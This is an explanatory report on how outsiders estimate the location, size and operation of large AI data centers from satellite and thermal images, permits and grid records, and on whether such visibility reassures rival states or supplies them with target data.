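# The Visibility of AI Data Centers: Target Data or Reassurance?

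## What outsiders can see of a large AI data center, and why it matters to rivals

An AI data center is a site of one or more buildings that house computer chips specialized for training or running artificial intelligence models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can find one and estimate its size from satellite images, the heat it gives off, building permits, and electricity records. Many governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, so rival states have good reason to look. What they learn may reassure them if the other side is building less than they feared. They also learn the location of a very expensive facility that cannot move. Knowing the location has mattered more since 2026, when attackers struck data centers and, in April, Iran released a threat video.

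Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centers, counts several buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator.

### Why the sites are so large

Training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, this would take about 400 million years. AI companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once. They also use many times more computing for experiments and unreleased models than for the final training run, and answering users' requests takes additional computing.

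The chips have to exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together in cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 processors, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about a tenth of that. Companies could instead spread a training run over several distant sites joined by fiber-optic cable. Ostrovsky thinks they may, because a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade and the largest power plant in the United States can produce only about 7 GW. In late 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would remain normal for another two years, though it thought this was far from certain.

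Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At these densities, moving air cannot carry the heat off fast enough, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to water. The water carries it outdoors to chillers (refrigeration machines with fans) or to cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water. This equipment needs open air, so it stands in rows around the halls or on their roofs.

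Outsiders can also see a data center's power equipment and the size of its site. High-voltage lines end at a substation near the halls, alongside rows of backup diesel generators. Plans for one site Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of these generators. Some sites also have gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometers, and around 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this kind would be much harder to hide from the rest of the world than the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, which makes the popular comparison between them a poor one.

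### Megawatts, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Analysts describe the size of a site in two ways, by its electricity and by its computing capacity.

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Published figures for the same site can differ because some give IT power, the electricity for the computing equipment alone, while others give total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads and is 20 to 50 percent higher. Both figures normally refer to capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

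The H100-equivalent expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used model, that would match the site's performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it as

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{N \times R}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

where N is the number of chips at the site, R is the peak number of operations that each can perform per second, and the divisor is the peak rate of one H100. The rates are for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows.

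A site with more electrical power than another can have less computing power. In late November 2026 the largest known site on both measures was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle was second by electrical power, with 1,037 MW, but had only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene had over a million with 824 MW. Chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, so a rival who measured only electricity would wrongly rank New Carlisle above Abilene in computing power.

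These figures also go out of date fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Where the information comes from

Optical satellites photograph the ground by reflected sunlight. Their usefulness depends on their spatial resolution and revisit time. Spatial resolution, as NASA's *Resolution* defines it, is the area of ground that one pixel covers. At ten-meter resolution, each pixel covers a square ten meters on a side. Revisit time, which NASA calls "temporal resolution", is how long a satellite takes to come back over the same place. A sharper instrument usually takes longer to return because it covers a narrower strip of ground. The American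 satellite Landsat 8 takes 16 days.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at ten-meter resolution, enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Epoch AI looks for a resolution of 30 centimeters or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. Such images are sold commercially, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so many buyers besides governments could afford them. Clouds and smoke block the view.

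Radar satellites send down microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, which works at night and, as NASA explains, through cloud. Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation to show which surfaces are warm, but their images are much less sharp than optical ones. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, unusually fine for a thermal satellite.

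Aircraft and drones get closer. In spring 2025, a flight over the first Colossus site in Memphis photographed 35 gas turbines where the permits allowed 15, and the company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. Such a flight over a rival's territory needs the rival's consent, which President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal would have arranged between the United States and the Soviet Union.

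Much of the evidence is in documents. Because diesel generators pollute, an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and even blueprints. Interconnection filings, which are requests or studies for connecting a large new load or power plant to the electricity grid, are another source. Utilities also make announcements. In May 2025, the Memphis utility said publicly that xAI, as the company was then called, was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. What governments publish varies between localities and even more between countries, so a rival of the United States can read more about American sites than Americans can read about sites in a closed country.

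Company statements are the easiest source to get but need the most checking. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that a satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

### Five things a rival may want to know

A rival may want to know that a site exists, where it is, how large it is, whether it is running, and what it is for. Outsiders learn these things in different ways, and some are much easier to learn than others.

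Outsiders can learn that a data center exists before they know exactly where it is. *The New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers knew the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. It is uncertain whether they could have done this without the tip. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst with no idea where to look could pick out even a very large data center from optical images alone, because the buildings may be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more confident, and write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Some of the disagreement may arise because confirming a suspected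 site is easier than searching a whole country for an unknown one.

Once outsiders know where a data center is, they can estimate its size, mostly from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

An ordinary photograph shows construction better than activity, but it sometimes contains clues that a site is running. In an image of a Meta site at Eagle Mountain, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* points to cars at the entrances and colored smears on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Heat is more direct evidence. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes a thermal image that showed activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. SatVu is advertising its own satellite, and its example is not a data center, but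 heat can reveal activity at a data center too.

Outsiders learn least about what a data center is used for. Its roof does not show whether the chips inside are training a new military system or answering questions about homework. Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Epoch AI often cannot establish who rents the chips at a site it has measured well, because the contracts are secret and one site may serve many customers at once.

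| What a rival may want to know | Help to an attacker | Help in calming a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there a site? | Adds it to the possible targets | Little for any one site; a great deal if the rival can be confident of having found them all |
| Location: where is it? | Indispensable, and good for as long as the building stands | None directly, but nobody can check the other facts without it |
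| Size: how much power and computing? | Shows which sites matter most | Puts a ceiling on what the owner can do there |
| Operation: is it running? | Separates working sites from empty shells | An unfinished or idle site is no immediate threat |
| Use: what is it for? | Helps in choosing between sites, but a strike does not require it | The most, because the fear is usually about use |

Outsiders can most easily learn a data center's location and rough size, and an attacker can do a great deal with both. A nervous rival wants to know how the data center is used and to be sure that the other state has no undeclared ones. Pictures of known sites cannot settle either point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore treats satellite and infrared images as a help in finding hidden sites, especially when combined with inspections of suspect ones.

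### Target data, reassurance and the temptation to strike first

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each fear that the other will soon have an AI system powerful enough to give it a decisive military lead. A's satellite photographs a new campus in B. The campus's location is target data, meaning information that helps an attacker choose, locate and strike a site. But the image also shows bare foundations and no substation, so B won't be able to use the campus for many months. This is reassurance, meaning evidence that lowers a rival's fear of what a state is doing or about to do. A therefore puts off any decision.

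A year later the same satellite shows finished halls with fans running. A's leaders may now decide to bomb the campus while there is still time. This would be preemption, which means attacking first because one expects the rival to attack or to gain a decisive lead. B's leaders can guess what A has seen and may consider striking first. A and B no longer have what strategists call crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high.

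Real estimates can also either reassure or alarm a rival. Accurate information reassures only when the truth is less alarming than what the rival feared. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one-eighteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. An American official who feared a Chinese lead might take some comfort from that, if the site is typical of China's largest. A Chinese official who looked up Colossus 2 in the same database would find little comfort.

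The visibility of large AI data centers raises three questions: how much outsiders can see, whether an owner could hide one, and whether being seen makes an attack more or less likely. Measurement and engineering can largely answer the first two. There is less evidence on the third, and much of it has to come from theory and the history of other weapons.

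## Estimating a data center's size from satellite images and permits

Most public figures for the size of AI data centers come from Epoch AI's database, which at the end of November 2026 covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. For most sites, the researchers count the cooling equipment in satellite images, convert the count into electrical power, and then convert the power into computing capacity. They check the results against permits and company statements where they can. Counting is easier than the two conversions, which both rely on assumptions. The second conversion needs more of them, so estimates of computing capacity in H100-equivalents are less certain than estimates of power in megawatts.

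### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. The researchers find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they also came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. If they know only the city or county and can't find the site in the images, they use AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more exact address.

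From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI distinguishes data halls by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the generators are also rectangular, some with visible exhaust stacks. An American substation usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

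The Federation's guide explains how to read the images in more detail than Epoch AI's does. Its author is a professional imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent. Backup generators have no fans, which distinguishes them from cooling units. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Gas turbines are bigger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. Images at 50-centimeter resolution show most of this equipment, but not the small fans on a chiller.

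The Federation presents these patterns as guidelines because designs differ between companies and countries. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors. A power plant may be many kilometers from the data center it supplies, and a substation next to a data center may serve other customers.

### Dating the construction

Satellite images taken over time show how far a site has progressed. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to check Khazna's announcements about its 100 MW site at Ajman. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this by showing disturbed soil and the outline of the site. The company also promised to have the site working by the third quarter of 2025, which was ambitious because most data centers take 18 to 30 months. In August 2025 the steel frame was still incomplete,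 and Khazna had already moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

It is harder to tell when a building starts running, because the owner installs many of the chips after the outside is finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates this date using an image and a post by Oracle, which owns the chips. In the image, from March 24, 2026, the third and fourth of the site's eight buildings looked complete but had fewer cars beside them than the first two. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, about what two buildings use. Epoch AI therefore put the start of the third and fourth buildings in late May. An analyst with only the March image could have dated the start two months too early.

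They had no such statement for the last two buildings at Abilene. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had looked seven months before it started running, so they assumed the eighth would take equally long and counted the last two buildings as running from November 1, 2026. A quarter of Abilene's published total of 1.019 million H100-equivalents therefore comes from an extrapolation.

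### From cooling equipment to electrical power

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team first wants to know a data center's power, but they often have little direct information about it, so they start from the cooling equipment.

To link the two, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that it could predict a unit's cooling capacity fairly well from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The researchers then calculate

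$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead, a number somewhat above 1, accounts for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. To get total facility power, the researchers multiply IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), the ratio of the site's total electrical capacity to its IT capacity. Unless they have better information, they use a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

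Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is Epoch AI's worked example. It shows a picture of one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and reports that its model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It then compares this with a permit, which gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

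$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 211.7\ \text{MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells (sections with a fan), and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would handle half the total flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

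Either the model overestimates cooling by a factor of two, or the picture's caption is wrong and the 210.5 MW is for both buildings. The second is much more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, which is reasonable for a building with about 105 MW of cooling but not for one with 210 MW. Epoch AI also gives 158 MW for two buildings at another site with seven towers per building. If the caption is wrong, the model's prediction was very accurate, at about 7.5 MW per fan.

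The applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, and the fact sheet never mentions Google. The evidence that this is the Omaha site is that the flow figure is identical and that Epoch AI lists the draft air permit among its sources for Omaha.

### What permits add

A permit can contain exact specifications that no satellite image would show. NDEE lists 82 backup generators for the two buildings, with the maximum rate at which each can burn fuel. Together they can burn diesel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel engines typically convert about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the generators could supply roughly 235 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, two buildings with 158 MW of IT power would need about 190 MW. The generators could supply all of that with about 45 MW left over, which is further evidence that the IT power estimate is about right.

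Epoch AI uses generator capacity to check its size estimates because many owners install enough generators to carry the site's peak load. But some install much less capacity, and this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers, so the check is less reliable at the sites that would interest a rival most.

Permits can also show the planned size of a campus's power supply before there is anything for a satellite to photograph. In January 2026 Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, applied to build a 933 MW gas power plant at its Goodnight campus in Texas. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, obtained documents showing that the plant would power two buildings and not connect to the grid.

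Such plans can change, even after construction begins. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites an expansion at Abilene that OpenAI withdrew from. An applicant's name can also give outsiders little idea of who will own the chips. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Public Notice* for another proposed data center lists the applicant as CLOP Omaha NE LLC.

Satellite images can also show whether a company is complying with its permit. After xAI began removing the extra gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, local authorities approved 15 permanent ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October 2025, so the company appeared to be within its limit.

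### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity, and others from the cooling model and the number of chips. The researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

A later statement from Oracle fits this choice. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said the customer had received six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. That is IT power, which at a peak PUE of about 1.4 corresponds to 147 MW of total facility power per building. But Epoch AI notes that Crusoe had reported the same 103 MW earlier, so the match mainly shows that two business partners gave consistent figures and is only weak evidence that the satellite method works.

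Epoch AI has reference values for several sites, such as estimates from the number of chips, and its cooling model's predictions lie between 77 and 118 percent of them. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for those as near-perfect. These results probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the largest error was greater before the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference values. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, though the researchers have not seen errors that large.

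Overall, estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure 80 percent of the time, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough to sort a rival's sites into large and small, but too rough to enforce a limit such as 100 MW per site, because a site with 130 MW could easily pass.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They might not have noticed a similar mistake if it had produced a believable number.

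The Federation of American Scientists used a simpler method at the first Colossus site, comparing the sizes of the substations. The Memphis utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Another looked about the same size in the satellite image, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility later announced a further 150 MW, which supported the inference. The Federation adds that Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The middle of that range was about right, but the range was too wide for a rival to tell whether the site was an ordinary large data center or among the biggest in the world at the time.

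### From power to computing capacity

Sometimes a company discloses which chips it has installed. Usually Epoch AI has to infer the type from estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. It then estimates the number of chips:

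$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead}}$$

The overhead covers everything else the computing equipment needs, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. It is about 1.74 for servers built around the B200.

One Abilene building, for example, has 103 MW of IT power, and a B200 in this kind of server draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Dividing 103,000 kilowatts by 1.2 × 1.74 gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI's published figure for the building is 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

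At Omaha, the estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip. The first and third buildings each have 79 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000, because the third opened two years later and probably has newer Google chips. If Google had filled it with older chips, the building would look the same from above but have far less computing capacity.

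The power estimate also gives a rough cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of a large AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. At that rate, Abilene cost about $31 billion.

### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the computing capacity in its database with the capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. On December 3, 2026, it put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. According to 404 Media, the share was 15 percent in November 2025. Epoch AI reported that it had reached 44 percent by mid-September 2026, with 86 sites. The database had 96 sites on November 27 and 99 at the end of that month.

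A site may be missing from Epoch AI's database for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI puts the largest sites first, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and has so far concentrated on the United States. It thinks data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's capacity. A government with its own satellites and analysts can probably find more than a small research group can. But a rival relying only on public sources would not know whether they were missing a fifth of the world's capacity or more than two-thirds.

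### Huawei's Horinger site

Measuring a Chinese site is harder because outsiders have fewer documents to work with. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, which the paper describes as the country's biggest data center tenant, is a private company and files no annual report with American regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the original sources are in Chinese. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own count of Chinese data centers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the confusion, but these obstacles are real.

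Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show how much an outsider can still learn from a data center's cooling equipment. The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers need far more cooling than that, so they concluded that the north zone probably has no powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. An estimate based on floor space would have included it. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

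They also found signs that some of the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapor above a cooling tower, and another shows colored smears on the fans, like those at Meta's Eagle Mountain site. According to a local government notice, the owner of the fourth building made a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and expects the building to start running in late December.

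Cooling equipment shows how much computing equipment a building could support, but some of the space may be empty. Epoch AI therefore multiplies its estimates for Horinger by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development area. This gives 170 MW for the three buildings already running. Huawei's buildings may be more or less full than its neighbors' buildings.

Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips the buildings hold from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimate that the three buildings have about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March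 2026, which they consider plausible.

The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, but at either end Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 in the United States. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has grown since, and Horinger would now be below 10 percent even at the top of the interval. The gap in IT power is narrower, at about 14 percent, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

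Horinger also seems to be among the largest sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. If their search was thorough, Horinger is a fair guide to the size of China's largest sites, though perhaps not for long, because Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in less than a year.

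### What the images leave out

Researchers who know who owns the chips do not always know who uses them. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's chips at Omaha but marks this as speculative. Researchers rely mostly on an AI company's own disclosures to estimate how much computing it has. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* starts from the company's figure for the total electrical capacity of its data centers. It concludes that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI. So a rival who assumed that every large site was training a frontier model would often be wrong.

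It is even harder to tell from images what the chips are doing, because they could switch tasks without any change outside. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images from the construction period might show where the rows of racks will go, which would help in estimating capacity but not in identifying the data center's purpose. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation accepts that nobody can see the chips, but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

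Some buildings do not allow even a broad estimate. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, though its researchers expect the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. The Federation of American Scientists adds that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, and that smaller data centers may occupy parts of existing commercial or industrial buildings. For sites like these, an outsider needs other evidence, such as the heat the building gives off or the electricity it draws.

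## What heat and electricity records add

A photograph of a finished data center often looks the same whether the chips inside are running or have not yet arrived. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count cooling towers in an optical image but cannot measure how fast their fans are turning, and that parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Heat and electricity are better evidence because a site running at 100 MW needs a supply of about 100 MW and releases nearly all of it as heat into the air or water.

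### What a thermal satellite measures

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer. A thermal satellite measures this radiation, from which analysts calculate the surface's temperature. The power that one square meter emits is

$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for most roofs and much lower for bare metal. At everyday temperatures, each extra degree adds about 6 watts per square meter.

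Only a small part of a data center's heat leaves as radiation. Suppose a 100 MW site has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment, all 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings. The extra radiation is about 1.2 MW, or roughly 1 percent of the site's heat. Moving air and evaporating water carry off nearly all the rest. How warm the equipment looks from above therefore depends on the weather and the type of cooling as well as the load. A thermal image is a much better guide to whether equipment is running than to how many megawatts the site is using.

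Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with a resolution of about 100 meters, so one pixel covers about 10,000 square meters. SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so one pixel covers about 12 square meters. A cooling unit of that size, 20 degrees warmer than the ground, would stand out if it filled one HotSat-2 pixel. In a Landsat image, it would raise the pixel's average temperature by about 0.02 degrees, too little to notice. If such units covered a quarter of the Landsat pixel, they would raise the average by 5 degrees. Landsat might therefore show that part of a large campus had warmed up, but seldom which building was responsible. The analyst would also have to rule out new roofs and paving, which heat up in the sun.

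Landsat measures long-wave infrared at around 11 micrometers, close to where surfaces at everyday temperatures emit most, while HotSat-2 measures mid-wave infrared at roughly 3 to 5 micrometers. The shorter waves let a small telescope produce a sharper image and make hot equipment stand out more, but in daytime the sensor also picks up some reflected sunlight. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record lists noon as the local time at which HotSat-2 crosses the equator northbound. Its southbound crossings come around midnight, when there is no reflected sunlight to interfere.

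### SatVu's claims

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal images to investors who want to know when a data center starts operating. The company claims that the startup is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement, and that the images show which substations and cooling units are under load. Its example is a single image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center because it also turns a lot of electricity into heat, but showing that a site has started up would take images from before and after.

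When SatVu (2025) released the Rockdale image in December 2025, it described the activity shown as near-real-time. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image most likely dates from 2023. The European Space Agency (ESA) confirms that an anomaly ended service from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, in December 2023. HotSat-2 did not launch until March 30, 2026, so SatVu had no working satellite when it made these claims about monitoring data centers.

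SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks infrared. The first images it released from HotSat-2, including the one of the Cuban refinery, all show energy sites. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that a resolution of 3.5 meters would probably show useful details of data centers, including heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but it leaves testing this to future research. Monitoring AI data centers with infrared satellites is therefore plausible, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of site.

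A cold image would also be ambiguous, because the site could have never run or the owner could have shut it down for maintenance that day. A series of cold images over several months would be much better evidence that the building was empty, and more reassuring to a rival.

### The gas turbines at xAI's sites

Thermal cameras on aircraft and drones have produced clearer evidence about named AI sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to tell when a data center is operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. The best-documented case concerns the gas turbines that powered xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis.

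The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reports that none of the 35 turbines at the xAI site had a permit. After the Center made the number public, the mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others there. A running gas turbine looks much like an idle one in an ordinary photograph, so the Center sent a photographer up in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* explains. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the thermal images showed 33 turbines giving off significant amounts of heat.

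Oil & Gas Watch reports that the Center calculated that all 35 turbines together could generate 421 MW. The images do not show how much of that capacity was in use. They also show turbines, not data halls. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot, which makes it much easier to detect than a cooling unit slightly warmer than the air.

xAI's environmental consultant argued that the company needed no permits, because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without one. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post that Willison (2025) published that June, quotes the remark from E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*. County officials also maintained that the turbines needed no permit. In May, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that xAI would keep about half of the operating turbines running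 until a second substation opened in the fall.

The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the Southern Environmental Law Center says the company had no permits. The Center's account is more likely, since the mayor had described the application for 15 turbines as pending.

xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2, this time placing the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator exempted them from permits because they would stay on trailers and remain for less than 12 months. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP, includes a thermal image from October 31, 2025, in which at least 9 of 18 turbines were running. Reporters at the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone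 there in late January 2026. As Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes, 15 of what were by then 27 turbines were running, while public records showed that xAI had used 18 since November at the latest. A thermal image captures one moment, so the number of hot turbines is only a minimum for the number in use.

Two weeks before Floodlight's flight, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeated its long-standing position that such turbines need permits. The Mississippi regulator replied that this did not change the exemption under state law. The EPA declined to answer Floodlight's questions about xAI's turbines, and xAI did not respond. The NAACP sued and by June 2026 had counted at least 57 turbines, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine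 Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in October a federal judge let the case proceed and rejected the argument that the turbines were "mobile sources". The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

### What utilities and grid operators disclose

A company that wants a large connection to the grid has to request it well before the site can run. Its interconnection filing typically gives how much power it wants, where it wants to connect and when. The utility or grid operator then studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the load, and what it would have to build. These documents can therefore provide early evidence that a site is coming, roughly where it will be and how large its owner wants it to be. They are weak evidence of whether the site is running, because they describe a future connection.

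Only some electricity records are public. American grid operators generally publish lists of proposed power plants, but large customers often ask utilities to keep their names confidential, and some rules restrict access to grid information for security reasons. Reports on large loads may give only regional totals. Even so, Epoch AI's sources include a 2024 report of new loads from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Many of those loads were large data centers.

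In Memphis, such information appeared early. The local utility published its plan for a 150 MW substation at the first Colossus site in July 2024, and by May 2025 the substation was supplying xAI. That month, according to Earthjustice, the utility disclosed that it had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power for Colossus 2, although xAI had made no final request. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 MW in August 2026. Readers of the utility's statement had learned the site's approximate scale 15 months earlier.

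Other requests never lead to construction. Developers may ask several utilities about the same project but build it in only one place, so adding up the requests can greatly overstate how much a country will build. A rival that relied on such a total might be alarmed by data centers that will never be built.

### Power that never passes through the grid

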